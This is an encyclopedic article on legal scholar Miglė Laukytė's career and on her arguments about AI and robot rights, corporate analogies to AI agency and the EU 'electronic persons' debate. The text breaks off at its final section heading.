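# Miglė Laukytė: career and work on the legal status of AI and on digital rights

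## Education, research posts and professorship

Miglė Laukytė, who publishes as Migle Laukyte, is a legal scholar who works on artificial intelligence (AI), robotics and human rights. She trained in Vilnius and Bologna and teaches at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, which lists her as associate professor in Artificial Intelligence and Law. Her best-known work concerns the legal status of AI. In papers from 2013 and 2017 she argued that robots and software could hold rights, and in a 2021 article she proposed that the law stop treating corporations and AI as persons. She also writes about people's rights against automated systems and advises the European Commission as a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies.

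A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which can own buildings, sign leases and owe damages in their own names.

Legal personhood is a status that the law confers, so it does not by itself imply a mind, feelings or moral worth. It also does not give every holder the same rights. For example, a company cannot marry, and a small child can inherit a house but cannot sell it without help.

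An artificial agent is a robot or computer program that acts in its surroundings without a human directly controlling each step. Examples include a program that searches for goods and orders them within a budget, and a robot that finds its own way around a warehouse. The law ordinarily treats such agents as things, so anyone harmed by one has to find a human being or a company to sue.

### Vilnius, Bologna and the patent thesis

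Laukyte completed master's programmes in Vilnius and Bologna before the University of Bologna awarded her a doctorate in law in 2010. During the doctorate, she also studied for a period at Harvard University's Kennedy School of Government. She then went to the European University Institute in Florence, whose biography of her names the doctoral programme as "Law and the New Technologies: Legal Informatics and IT Law". She had experience in both IT law and legal informatics, which is the use of computing in legal work. UPF's list of her research projects includes the Automated Legal Intelligent System (ALIS), a European project that ran from 2006 to 2009.

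She defended the thesis on 14 July 2010. In *Law and Science through the Lens of Patent Law and Software Agents*, Laukyte (2010) studied how law relates to science and technology by looking at patents as they apply to software agents. A patent is a time-limited right to stop others from using an invention, and software agents are programs that do tasks for a user with some independence. Her main argument was that nobody can understand the relation by looking at law and science alone, because other factors intervene and finding them takes other disciplines. This conclusion is about method and leaves open whether any particular program deserves a patent.

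Her later summaries of the thesis differ slightly in emphasis. At the EUI she described it as a study of how patent law treats intelligent programs. Later, in her Madrid CV, she described it as a dissertation on the "current and future legal regulation" of such programs, which sounds closer to the work she was doing by then.

After her doctorate she stayed in Bologna as a postdoctoral fellow at CIRSFID, the law school's centre for the history, philosophy and sociology of law and for computer science and law. There she also became an assistant editor of *A Treatise of Legal Philosophy and General Jurisprudence*, a multi-volume reference work published by Springer. Her research continued to draw on several disciplines, as her thesis had. *Software agents as boundary objects* (Laukyte, 2012) examines how lawyers, AI researchers and software engineers build an application together when each group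 understands a software agent differently. She explains this with a concept from the social study of science. A boundary object is something that different groups use in their own ways but that keeps enough common shape for them to cooperate over it. On her account, the builders of a software agent do not need to agree on what an agent is before they start.

The EUI biography also describes two problems she wanted to pursue. The first was how to ascribe liability for the acts of highly sophisticated programs, whether to humans, to artificial agents, or to both in shares. The second was what legal status artificial agents should have in future, and why. She worked on the first in Florence as part of a large team, and the second became the subject of her own fellowship in Madrid.

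### Florence: liability when machines share the work

Laukyte was a Max Weber Postdoctoral Fellow at the EUI from 2012 to 2014 and then a research associate in its law department, where she worked on ALIAS (Addressing Liability Impact of Automated Systems). Her joint papers from ALIAS date from 2013, when she was still a fellow. The project ran in 2012–13 and its successor, ALIAS II, in 2014–15. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, co-financed both on behalf of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European Union's partnership for modernising air traffic management.

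The legal problem predated Laukytė's arrival. Contissa (2011), in *Addressing Liability of Automated Systems in Air Traffic Management*, observed that liability fell mainly on the operators responsible for air traffic control and navigation, and expected highly automated technology to unsettle that arrangement. An inquiry into a collision can start with the controller if the controller makes every decision, but once a machine gathers the information, proposes a manoeuvre or carries it out, the fault may lie with whoever designed, bought, tested or maintained the machine, and different bodies of law cover each of them. Contissa, Laukyte and colleagues (2013), in *Liability and automation*, added that national and supranational liability rules differ and that a rule holding people to account can work against safety. They proposed a framework for liability in aviation and applied the project's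 method to real accidents and to a hypothetical case with an unmanned aircraft.

ALIAS's main product was a procedure called the Legal Case. *The legal case* (Sartor, Contissa and colleagues, 2013) describes it as usable both during a system's design and after the system enters service, for instance in an accident investigation. A lawyer, called the "Legal Analyst", works through it with engineers and specialists in human factors, the study of how people perform alongside machines. *Classification and Argumentation Maps as support tools for liability assessment in ATM* (Contissa, Sartor and colleagues, 2013) sets out the procedure's four steps (ATM stands for air traffic management).

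1. The team describes the system and its level of automation. One table splits the work into gathering and analysing information, choosing an action and carrying it out, and records how much of each the human and the machine do. A second table shows which humans are responsible for what. The team then lists possible failures. Some are active errors, such as an operator's unsafe act or a broken component, which lead directly to an accident. Others are latent conditions, such as bad maintenance or training, which can lie unnoticed for weeks.
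2. The Legal Analyst connects each failure to possible liabilities and tests them. Suppose the processors in a collision-avoidance system lack the capacity to update its advice. That could make the manufacturer liable for a defective product, but it could also raise organisational or managerial liability. Diagrams lay out the argument for each liability, the objections to it and the replies to those objections.
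3. The team looks for a division of liability that everyone involved can accept, often by contract. It can reduce a party's liability, increase it or move it to someone else.
4. The team presents its findings. If the parties agree, the results go into the design documents and contracts; if they do not, they can reconsider the legal arrangement, the division of tasks or the deployment itself.

The paper's discussion of faulty software shows how the second and third steps fit together. Product liability covers only products, so the first question is whether the software is legally a product or a service. If it is a product, an unreasonably dangerous design can make it defective. The manufacturer may reply that the design matched the state of the art at the time or complied with technical standards, although compliance alone is not enough to avoid liability. But if buyer and seller have agreed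 in their contract that the producer is strictly liable for defects, meaning liable without proof of fault, the state-of-the-art defence may no longer apply.

It is unclear how well the procedure works. Contissa and colleagues called it a prototype and supported it with worked examples, but they did not compare projects that used it with projects that did not. They reported great interest from the industry, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking reported that an ALIAS conference at the EUI drew the European Commission, the aviation safety agency EASA, manufacturers, universities and staff associations.

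These maps are relevant to Laukyte's own second problem, the legal status of artificial agents, because the only possible bearers of liability in them are human beings or organisations: pilots, air traffic controllers, air carriers, service providers and manufacturers. More automation shifts liability from one of these parties to another, but never to the machine.

In this period she regularly wrote with Giuseppe Contissa, Giovanni Sartor and Hanna Schebesta, all at the EUI, and with Paola Lanzi, Patrizia Marti and Paola Tomasello of Deep Blue, a company in Rome. Anna Masutti joined them for the journal article. Sartor had also co-edited the volume containing Laukytė's paper on boundary objects.

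### Madrid: the corporation as precedent

Laukyte held a CONEX–Marie Curie fellowship at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid from 14 September 2015 to 30 June 2019. The European Union, Spanish ministries and Santander Bank jointly funded it. Her project was ALLIES, short for "Artificially InteLLigent EntitIES: Their Legal Status in the Future". According to her university profile, she planned to study how the law had responded in the past to entities without legal recognition, especially corporations, and whether those responses could still work for AI.

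The project's two questions were whether lawyers can deal with AI within the legal framework they have already built for corporations, and which analogies between corporations and AI could serve as a basis for giving AI rights in the future. The answer to the first could be yes even if AI is given no rights, since a legislature could borrow registration or compulsory insurance from business law and apply them to AI systems. The wording of the second question suggests that she leaned towards giving AI rights, since it covers only possible grounds for rights and not reasons against them.

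The comparison between AI and corporations suited her post in the private law department, where she co-taught commercial law, the field in which students normally learn about the company as a legal person. It also featured in her talks on corporate agency and AI in Cambridge in 2017, on "people, corporations and AI" in Israel in 2018, and on "AI as a Legal Person" in Montreal in 2019. In a short piece from 2017, she discussed personhood in the context of the debate on autonomous weapons.

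In Madrid she also began working on human rights. From 2017 she belonged to a research group on human rights, the rule of law and democracy, and to an academic unit on human rights, disability and technologies. She ran the activities, website and annual conference of DERTECNIA, which appears to be the same unit, although UC3M gives its full name with "diversity" instead of "disability". In 2017–18 she took part in a study of principles for regulating citizens' rights in the digital environment, led by Tomás de la Quadra-Salcedo, and she wrote a chapter on robots and healthcare for a book on digital rights that he co-edited. In 2019 she and Rafael de Asís Roig led a €2,479.34 commission from the University of Vigo for advice on risks to rights and the quality of consent. That year she also worked on SECURHOME, a project that used AI and connected sensors to detect changes in the behaviour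 of elderly people.

She wrote the 2017 e-book *Robótica y Derecho de Consumo* (Robotics and Consumer Law) with M. Feliu and A. Zornoza, and the Community of Madrid published it. The book is closer to this work than to ALLIES. Consumer law protects people who buy goods and services for private use, so it treats a household robot as a product and the buyer as the party whose rights are at stake. Laukyte was therefore asking, in the same years, what a robot's owner could claim from its seller and whether a robot might someday have claims of its own. Nothing in law prevents both kinds of claim, but the second treats the robot as more than a product.

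### Barcelona: from cyberlaw to artificial intelligence and law

According to Pompeu Fabra University's teaching record, Laukyte taught her first courses there in the academic year 2019–20, one on commercial law and one on law and new technologies. Her Madrid fellowship had ended in June 2019, so she most likely took up the post that autumn.

In 2023, Euro-CASE's biography *Migle Laukyte* still called her a tenure-track professor in cyberlaw and cyber rights. By 2026, UPF was using the title associate professor in Artificial Intelligence and Law. A tenure-track post is a fixed-term contract that can lead to a permanent one, and the subject of hers seems to come from a job advertisement. Mladiinfo's *Postdoctoral tenure-track position UPF-La Caixa on Cyberlaw and Cyber rights* reproduces the call, which closed on 15 November 2018. It offered a five-year contract to someone with a doctorate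 in law and three years of postdoctoral experience in the field. A departmental committee would assess the holder a year before the contract ended. After a favourable assessment, the holder had a year to obtain the accreditation from the Catalan university quality agency required for a permanent position. The call does not name Laukyte, but the subject is identical and the dates fit, since five years from autumn 2019 end in 2024.

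She sits on the university's Research Commission and, according to *Migle Laukyte*, a 2026 speaker biography from 4YFN, has coordinated the doctorate in law since 2022. The coordinator chairs the programme's academic committee. According to UPF, the committee sets additional admission criteria, appoints tutors and thesis directors, reviews each student's research plan every year and authorises the submission of theses.

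Laukytė belongs to UPF's Evolution of Institutions Observatory research group, as does Oriol Mir Puigpelat, a professor of administrative law. Both took part in two projects between 2020 and 2023. Mir Puigpelat led the one on the use of AI by public administrations in a democratic state under the rule of law. The University of Luxembourg led the other, INDIGO, on information in the European Union's digitalised government, and Mir Puigpelat was its principal investigator for Spain. Laukytė also worked on two projects under Joan Picó Junoy, one on procedural law and another, which ran until 2025, on the challenges that new technology poses for the law of evidence. The most recent project UPF lists for her is the Artemisa International Chair of Cybersecurity, for 2023–2026. Spain's national cybersecurity institute finances it, and Vanesa Daza, of UPF's department of information and communication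 technologies, directs it.

These projects have moved her work somewhat away from robot rights, and her teaching has followed. Since 2020–21 she has taught an undergraduate course on law and technology, and since 2023–24 part of a course on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in data processing. She teaches master's students "Cyberlaw: From Cyberspace to Metaverse" and classes on new technologies and crime. Summer Schools in Europe's *From Data to AI* describes a two-week summer course in July 2026 that starts with personal data and why the European Union protects it, then moves on to AI.

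Laukytė has taught on the master's programme in legal theory in Frankfurt since 2016. She has also returned to Lithuania to teach at Vytautas Magnus University, covering AI and law in 2020–21 and privacy in 2023. She sits on the board of the Gregorio Peces-Barba Institute of Human Rights at Carlos III University in Madrid. In 2025 she joined the editorial board of *Derechos y Libertades*, a journal of legal philosophy and human rights for which she used to review.

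## The argument that artificial agents could hold rights

Between 2013 and 2019 Laukytė based arguments for robot rights on comparisons with animals, companies and the natural environment. The comparison with companies, which she set out most fully in 2017, is the most developed.

### From animals to robots

The capabilities approach is the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's view that justice requires protecting what a being is able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, play and practical reason, and holds that a dignified life requires a minimum level of each. Her book *Frontiers of Justice* extends the approach to people with disabilities, people in other countries and nonhuman animals. Jennifer Davidson explains in a law review note that John Rawls's theory of justice did not adequately cover these three groups. Faunalytics' *Animal Ethics* counts nine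 of the ten capabilities as part of animals' nature.

Laukyte (2013) extended the same reasoning in *The capabilities approach as a bridge between animals and robots*. If a being's claim to protection depends on what it can do to live a dignified life, rather than on its inherent worth, it need not be human. Animals already qualify, so intelligent, autonomous robots could too, once they have capabilities to protect. Her claim was about the future, and she concluded only that the approach "might be the right way" to deal with robots.

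The idea of a dignified life is hard to apply to robots. A dog shut in a cage cannot run and play, which is bad for the dog. A warehouse robot locked in a cupboard cannot use its ability to navigate, but it is unclear why that would be bad for the robot. If an ability were enough for a claim, many ordinary machines would have one. If a being must also have a good of its own, the analogy with animals needs an account of what is good for a robot. The animal side of the analogy is also in doubt, since Davidson finds inconsistencies in Nussbaum's treatment of animals.

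A year later, in *Artificial agents*, a paper for the Robo-Philosophy conference, Laukyte (2014) still judged artificial agents by their capacities but drew instead on a theory of groups. A group agent is an organised group that people can treat as acting and deciding as one. The term comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who published *Group Agency* in 2011. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives firms, courts, universities, churches and states as examples. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, because treating them as one does not explain their behaviour any better. List also calls Laukyte's papers of 2014 and 2017 the most extensive earlier discussion of the parallel he draws between groups and AI.

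Companies support her argument better than animals do in one respect, because the law already gives companies rights and did so without first deciding whether they can suffer.

### Rationality and interaction

Laukyte (2017), in *Artificial agents among us*, argued that artificial agents should have rights similar to those of group agents, such as companies, if they meet the same conditions. She reasons that the law gives rights to companies, which are not human, so it cannot consistently deny them to a robot merely for not being human. She takes a right to be an entitlement that others must respect, and she attaches duties to it. For example, an agent with the right to make a contract must also perform the contract.

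Laukytė sets four conditions: rationality, interaction, responsibility and personhood. Rationality and interaction are abilities. Once an agent has them, people can ascribe to it the attributes of responsibility and personhood.

Laukytė tests for rationality using List and Pettit's basic account of an agent, in which an agent represents how things are and how they should be, and can act to close the gap. A thermostat that registers 15°C, has a target of 25°C and turns the heating on passes this test. A thermostat with the same reading and target that sets the temperature to 10°C fails, because it has both representations but processes them in a way that makes no sense.

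Laukytė relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. She does not think that a thermostat actually wants a warm room. People take this stance towards a chess program when they predict its next move by asking which move would win. The method works regardless of what is going on inside the machine, and it also works for companies, which have no conscious mind.

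This makes rationality an easy condition to meet. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) observes that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately as agents under List and Pettit's definition, and that the two philosophers use a simple robot as an example. Laukyte agrees that rationality is not enough for rights, since a thermostat meets the condition and nobody would give it rights on that basis.

Interaction is supposed to supply part of what is missing. Agents act among other agents, so what one does can harm or benefit another, which raises the questions of who was entitled to the benefit and who must answer for the harm. Agents also take on roles, which bring expectations and needs. But Laukytė defines interaction in two ways. In some places she requires an ability to interact intelligently or sensibly with others, while elsewhere she says that any agent interacts simply by acting, because every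 environment contains other agents. Under the weaker definition, the thermostat again meets the condition as soon as someone is in the room, so the argument depends almost entirely on responsibility and personhood.

### Responsibility and the child soldier

List and Pettit set three requirements for holding an agent responsible. The agent must face a choice in which something good or bad is at stake (normative significance), be able to judge the options in those terms (normative judgement), and control which option it takes. Laukytė finds the same requirements in the law of negligence, where breaching a duty presupposes someone able to understand what was at stake, and causing harm, in the legal sense, presupposes that they could have controlled the outcome.

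Her test case is a military robot in a war zone that comes across a child soldier preparing to shoot at civilians. The robot can fire, disable the child in some other way or do nothing. Each option has moral consequences whether or not the robot's program accounts for them, so the robot cannot avoid making a normatively significant choice.

Normative judgement requires much more. The robot would have to recognise which facts matter morally and then decide whether using deadly force on a child or leaving the civilians exposed is the lesser evil. Laukytė sees valid reasons on both sides and thinks the decision would be hard for any human.

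On control, the question is whether the robot decides or its designers have already decided for it. List and Pettit compare a company's employees to a person's neurons, which do not deprive the person of control. Laukytė extends the comparison to artificial agents, arguing that designers do not deprive them of all control. The comparison is inexact because neurons are part of the person, whereas designers are outside the robot and may have finished their work years earlier. That difference arguably helps her case, since it leaves designers further from the robot's decisions than employees are from a company's.

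Laukyte calls normative judgement the most difficult requirement for a machine to meet. Unlike a company, a robot has no members to make moral judgements on its behalf. A company's directors, for example, can see that a cheaper design would injure customers and vote against it.

She offers three replies. Robots could learn by watching people, and if the people behave rightly, the robots will too. Nothing in a robot's programming rules out real moral reasoning in future. Until then, observers can take the intentional stance, interpreting a robot's behaviour as consistent with moral reasoning without supposing that it has a mind.

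The reply about imitation is the weakest. Laukytė concedes that a robot may not understand what is right about the behaviour it copies, yet as she states the requirement, an agent must understand that its choice has moral consequences. The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon cites a sharper version of this criticism from Johnson and Axinn, who argued in 2014 that autonomous robots only mimic ethics. In their view, robots lack the imagination to consider what would happen if everyone acted on the same principle, and the free will to choose a moral life. The point about imagination may be troubling even if responsibility does not need that kind of free will. A robot that only copies will have few examples involving a child soldier. And since people disagree about such a case, someone must decide whose conduct is right before the robot starts learning.

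Her appeal to future technology leaves open the possibility that machines will reason morally, but gives no reason to expect it. This does not undermine her thesis, which concerns only what should follow if a machine meets the conditions, but the thesis may have few applications. List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents or some arrangement transfers liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to him, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways of checking a system's quality. If that is right, industry could deploy capable robots for a long time without building one that passes Laukytė's test.

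### Acting like a person and being one

Laukytė's 2017 article treats personhood as a capacity, not a legal status. She adopts List and Pettit's view that a person is a knowledgeable and competent party to a system of obligations, someone who can owe things to others and be owed things in return. They judge this capacity by performance. Laukytė rejects human appearance as a test because even a mannequin looks human. She also rejects asking what an agent is in its essence, because that leads to abstract principles that can be interpreted in any number of ways.

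To extend the idea from companies to machines, she compares it with the Turing test, in which a machine shows intelligence by holding a conversation that an observer cannot tell from a human one. Other writers have proposed similar tests for consciousness, intelligence and personhood. In each test, what a thing can do is evidence of a hidden quality, and none of the tests applies only to groups. She concludes that an artificial agent that can take part in a system of obligations could be a person in the same sense as a company.

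The obvious objection is that an agent could behave like a person without being one. This objection fails on a strictly performative view, which defines a person as whatever performs in the right way. But Laukyte does not hold strictly to that view, because she says that agents which are not persons fall short by lacking an *awareness* of what others expect of them. A machine might simulate that awareness, so performance becomes a sign of personhood and could mislead.

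List himself distinguishes between being an agent and being successfully interpreted as one. He treats successful interpretation as good evidence of agency, but holds that an agent must actually have representations, goals and the capacity to act on them. He still reaches a conclusion close to Laukytė's, that under certain conditions AI systems might qualify as responsible agents and hold limited rights and legal personhood. He would consider a stronger moral status only for machines with conscious experience, a prospect he calls very hypothetical.

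### Two differences between companies and robots

One of two objections Laukytė considers to comparing robots with companies is that companies consist of people and robots do not. Following List and Pettit, she replies that a group agent is a single entity and more than a collection of members. Neighbours who push a car together are simply acting jointly, whereas a company has to exist before anyone can act for it. She also finds this point in Chief Justice John Marshall's 1819 opinion in *Trustees of Dartmouth College v. Woodward*, a leading American case on corporations. She argues that if a company's agency does not lie in its members, a robot's lack of members is no obstacle to the comparison.

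Later writers have continued to object to the analogy between AI systems and corporations. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) maintains that it fails in crucial respects because people can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that corporate personhood developed to let groups of humans act together for a common purpose. List, who favours the analogy, grants that humans make up a group agent but usually only create an AI system. He thinks this makes the AI system more independent, much as adult children are agents distinct from their parents.

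Laukyte's reply shows that a company is more than the sum of its members, but not that it could do without them. Her own treatment of responsibility suggests that it could not, since the members supply the company's moral judgement. A robot has no human members to do this. She sets that difference aside here, although it is what made normative judgement so hard for the robot.

One can also accept the comparison and reject her conclusion. Hakli and Mäkelä, whom List cites as taking the contrary position, argued in 2019 that neither robots nor collective agents are morally responsible. If they are right, a robot's resemblance to a company does not make it morally responsible.

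The other reason concerns autonomy. A group gets its autonomy from its members through its procedures. The decision depends on the majority in a democratic group and on the dictator in a tyrannical one, and outsiders often cannot infer each member's view from the group's decision. An artificial agent gets its autonomy from its designers and can then extend it through experience. Laukyte gives three marks of such autonomy: the agent learns from experience, acts over a long period, and does so without direct control by humans or other agents.

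Sceptics may say that this is too little autonomy for a responsible member of society. Laukytė replies that the present limits are technological and that a minimum level of autonomy means little without considering how an agent uses it.

AI agents in use in 2026 meet the three marks unevenly. *From Slaves to Synths?* notes that electronic agents already conclude trades and negotiate digital contracts for humans. Such programs can run for long periods without a person approving each step, so they come close to meeting two of the marks. Learning, the third, is harder to assess. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, does most of its learning in training, before it is used. Information it gains while working is often stored in notes, which leave the model itself unchanged. Those notes may count as learning by the whole system, but hardly as learning by the model alone.

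*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes similar criteria from Haidemariam: intentionality, autonomy, adaptivity and sociality. Adaptivity resembles Laukytė's learning, and sociality resembles her condition of interaction. The same paper reports that Barandiaran and Almendros concluded in 2025 that the language models of the time were not agents. People could accept that conclusion and still disagree about whether systems built around a model, with tools, memory and a task to finish, are agents.

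### Enabling rights and the question of who benefits

If an artificial agent met all four conditions, Laukyte would give it enabling rights, which are designed to let an agent use its particular capacities. She compares them with Rawls's primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities and income, which any rational person would want whatever else they want. Unlike primary goods, which are the same for everyone, enabling rights vary with the agent's capacities, but any rational agent, human or not, can hold them.

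Laukytė's main illustration is the corporation's ability to sue and be sued. She traces it to the *Dartmouth College* case and attributes it to the growing role of corporations and a wish to encourage economic growth and risk-taking. A capacity is therefore only part of the case for a right, and lawmakers also have to ask what kind of society the right would help to create. Corporate rights have expanded greatly since then. Early British and American corporations could not control other corporations, but in 2014 the US Supreme Court let closely held companies assert religious convictions in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. Laukytė does not list rights that robots should have, and she warns against using this history to justify rights for either corporations or robots.

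She also sees a risk in defining capacities too broadly. Agents with equal capacities would have equal rights, so too broad a definition of rationality would give machines the same rights as people.

Here Laukyte disagrees with List and Pettit, who would recognise a group agent's rights only so far as this benefits human beings. She calls their position anthropocentric but reasonable for groups, because people create them. But she argues that people also depend on groups, since nobody lives in complete isolation. She therefore prefers what she calls an inter-relational viewpoint, which means asking what kind of social environment a right would create and whether we would like to live in it.

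The disagreement is smaller than these labels suggest. The "we" who would like to live there are human beings, and Laukyte says the inter-relational question is about how we can "improve our lot". She accepts that her question and List and Pettit's may give the same answer in any given case. The practical difference is that she would count slow and indirect effects on society that a narrower test of human benefit could miss. An argument that robots have claims even when humans gain nothing would need some other basis.

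### Environmental ethics

Laukyte (2019), in *Against human exceptionalism*, looked for that basis in Deep Ecology, the Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess's view that nature has value whether or not it is useful to people. She proposed treating artificially intelligent entities, by which she meant future machines with human-like general intelligence, as part of a shared environment. Deep Ecology uses the word "life" broadly enough to include rivers and landscapes, so she saw no reason to exclude artificial entities from it. She found one of Naess's eight principles, that humans should interfere less with the nonhuman world, especially awkward to apply because machines exist only as a result of human interference.

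The chapter answers two objections. The first is that machines are neither alive nor sentient. Laukyte replies that Deep Ecologists already value mountains, and that moral consideration can rest on relationships instead of inner properties. She cites the ecologist Kortetmäki's argument that the Finnish lakes polluted by the Talvivaara nickel mine deserve consideration because people have special relationships with them. The second objection is that humans created AI, unlike nature, and so may use it as they like. She answers that people also created many dog breeds, which does not entitle them to mistreat the dogs.

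The example of dogs shows that making something does not entitle the maker to abuse it. It does not show that something without sentience can hold rights, because dogs can suffer. The example of lakes is also limited, since a duty to protect a place that people love may be a duty to those people. Most environmental ethicists would resist extending the argument to machines. According to *Consider the Xenobot*, which disputes the consensus, they agree almost unanimously that artefacts have no moral standing because artefacts are not alive and have no interests.

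A mountain would fail the first condition of the 2017 test because it doesn't represent or pursue anything. The 2019 argument from Deep Ecology might give people a reason not to destroy a robot needlessly, as it gives them a reason not to level a mountain, but it gives no reason to let the robot sign contracts or to make it pay damages. The company remained the better model for such powers and duties, and Laukyte returned to it in 2021, this time to reject the metaphor of the person for both companies and AI.

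## The proposal to treat corporations and AI as machines, not persons

Laukytė changed her position during a political dispute over whether robots should become legal persons. The dispute began in 2017, when the European Parliament, in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, asked the European Commission to propose legislation on robots and suggested that the most advanced ones might one day become "electronic persons". Experts in robotics, law and ethics responded with an open letter to the Commission. Laukytė discusses the letter in her 2021 article.

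### Electronic persons and the open letter

The Parliament was concerned about harm that nobody can trace to a human mistake. For example, a delivery robot might leave the factory in good order and later learn to save time by cutting across a cycle path. A cyclist who crashes into it may be unable to prove that the robot had a manufacturing defect or that its owner could have foreseen the shortcut. The Parliament thought the traditional rules might not identify anyone who had to pay in such cases.

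The resolution listed six measures for the Commission to study. Five dealt with insurance, compensation funds and a public register of robots, and one of these would have let manufacturers, owners and users limit their liability by paying into a fund. Only the sixth concerned electronic persons, who would compensate for the damage they caused, and this status was to be created "in the long run". Under the resolution, responsibility for the time being "must lie with a human and not a robot". According to Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019), Mady Delvaux, the politician behind the proposal, wanted to start a discussion about liability and did not claim that electronic personhood was the best answer.

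Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote the open letter in March 2018. *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018) reports that it had 257 signatories by 8 June. *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (Cuddy, 2018) quotes the signatories as saying that the new status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They thought the Parliament had overrated what robots could do, partly because of science fiction.

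They also rejected both existing models for a legal person, in passages that Gizmodo reprinted. They argued that a robot with the legal status of a human being would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity, which would conflict with people's rights. The legal status of a company would not suit a robot either, because human beings represent and direct a company.

The argument about human rights does not really address the Parliament's suggestion, which concerned a duty to pay for damage. Companies already have such duties without having a right to dignity. The argument about companies is more awkward for Laukytė, who argued in 2017 that a company's agency does not lie in its members. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at Harvard who had not signed the letter, raised a more practical objection. She told Gizmodo that electronic personhood would give manufacturers the wrong incentives. If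 the robot owes the damages, its maker has less reason to make it safe.

The Parliament later changed course. Mocanu (2022), in *Gradient Legal Personhood for AI Systems*, reports that in a 2020 resolution it saw "no need" to give such technologies legal personality. The main difficulty was that a liable party needs assets to pay with. A delivery robot has none, so someone would have to give it money before the cyclist could collect anything. Compulsory insurance would pay the cyclist without making the robot a person.

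### The case against the word "person"

Laukytė had been writing about AI and personhood since at least *Artificial and autonomous* (2012), which starts from the observation that the law usually attributes autonomy and personhood to humans. Her Montreal talk appeared as a five-page paper, *AI as a legal person* (2019), whose keywords include "legal personhood" and "corporation".

In *The intelligent machine*, Laukyte (2021) proposes that neither corporations nor AI be treated as persons. She argues that lawyers made a mistake when they stopped clearly separating legal persons from human persons, because people can then reason that persons have certain rights, a corporation is a person, and so the corporation has those rights. She cites the company lawyers John Armour, Henry Hansmann and colleagues, who had noticed people deducing even ethnicity and civil rights from legal personality alone.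 If AI systems became persons too, they could claim human rights in the same way.

One of her examples is the US Supreme Court's decision in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*. The Green family, who owned a chain of craft shops, objected on religious grounds to federal rules that required the company's health plan to cover certain contraceptives. A federal statute protects "a person's exercise of religion", and the Court held that the word "person" included closely held companies such as Hobby Lobby. Laukytė thinks the metaphor made this step easy. If the company and its owners are both persons, giving both the same right seems unproblematic, and in theory the company could be given any human right.

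The case supports her only in part. The majority also reasoned that protecting the company protected the people who owned it, and this reasoning does not depend on the metaphor. If the law classed Hobby Lobby as a machine, the Greens could still object to what the rules made them do with it. American courts have also refused companies some rights that human beings hold, including the privilege against self-incrimination, so the word "person" may encourage judges to extend rights but does not oblige them to extend every one.

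Laukytė also worries about what corporations do with their position, citing the Enron scandal and a large literature on corporate greed. She expects AI built for profit alone to follow the same course. She also cites the cultural theorist Sheryl Hamilton, who in 2009, when bots were far simpler, criticised the practice of giving them human personalities.

Her replacement metaphor, the intelligent machine, comes from the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, whose *Rights, Persons, and Organizations* first appeared in 1986. Dan-Cohen distinguishes between the view that law exists to protect the autonomy and freedom of individuals and the view that it exists to promote the welfare of society. He argues that corporations can justify their rights by appealing to welfare but generally not to autonomy. A newspaper company's right to publish, for example, would depend on what the public gains from newspapers,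 whereas a citizen may voice an opinion even if it benefits nobody.

Dan-Cohen allows for exceptions, accepting that corporations can sometimes assert rights on grounds similar to those that justify human rights, including rights they derive from individuals. Laukytė mentions this in a note but does not pursue it. This is a large gap, since a company that invokes its owners' religious freedom is arguably claiming such a derived right.

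### Two companies without people

Dan-Cohen tests the metaphor with a story about a company that gradually loses its people. As Reyes (2021) retells the beginning, Rupert Personless and several partners set up a corporation to make small widgets. It hires employees, runs factories and sells shares to the public. The company then buys back all its shares, which leaves it without owners. Computers replace the last managers and workers, and the company goes on making widgets.

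Laukytė calls this company Personless, Inc. On her account, it can exercise rights only under private law, which governs dealings between private parties, and only as long as those rights are directly or indirectly connected with its goals. It could therefore buy steel, own its factory and sue a customer who did not pay, but it could not claim a religious exemption from a statute, because that is a claim against the state and falls under public law.

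Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a similar company that could be set up under existing law. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki credits him with demonstrating in 2014 that anyone can give an algorithm legal personhood by putting it in control of a limited liability company. A founder sets up the company, adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the program determines, and then withdraws. The program itself is still not a legal person, but it can use the company's power to make contracts and own property. Bayern's company is legally like any other, and Laukytė points out that it can exercise rights under public law as well as private law.

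The examples suit her argument because the two companies could run on identical software and still differ in legal status. Bayern's company has the rights that come with the form of a company, while Personless, Inc. has only those its business needs.

However, the division between private and public law may be too blunt for this purpose. If a town council wrongly ordered the widget factory to close, Personless, Inc. would need a hearing or an appeal. Both are matters of public law, but they are also closely connected with making widgets. A strict limit to private law would rule out an appeal that a test based only on the company's goals would allow.

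Bayern's company could also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for harm. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil", which means looking behind a company to see whether its owners should answer for what it did. Laukytė warns that judges who do this may one day find an algorithm whose workings nobody can readily examine. She also cites Thomas Burri's argument that one EU member state could open the whole Union to such companies, because freedom of establishment requires the other states to recognise any company it has recognised.

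A new metaphor would not by itself stop any of this, because a founder can use the arrangement as long as company law allows it. A legislature that agreed with Laukytė would have to change the law, perhaps by requiring every company to have a human member or by limiting the rights of companies that have none.

### What Laukytė gave up and what she kept

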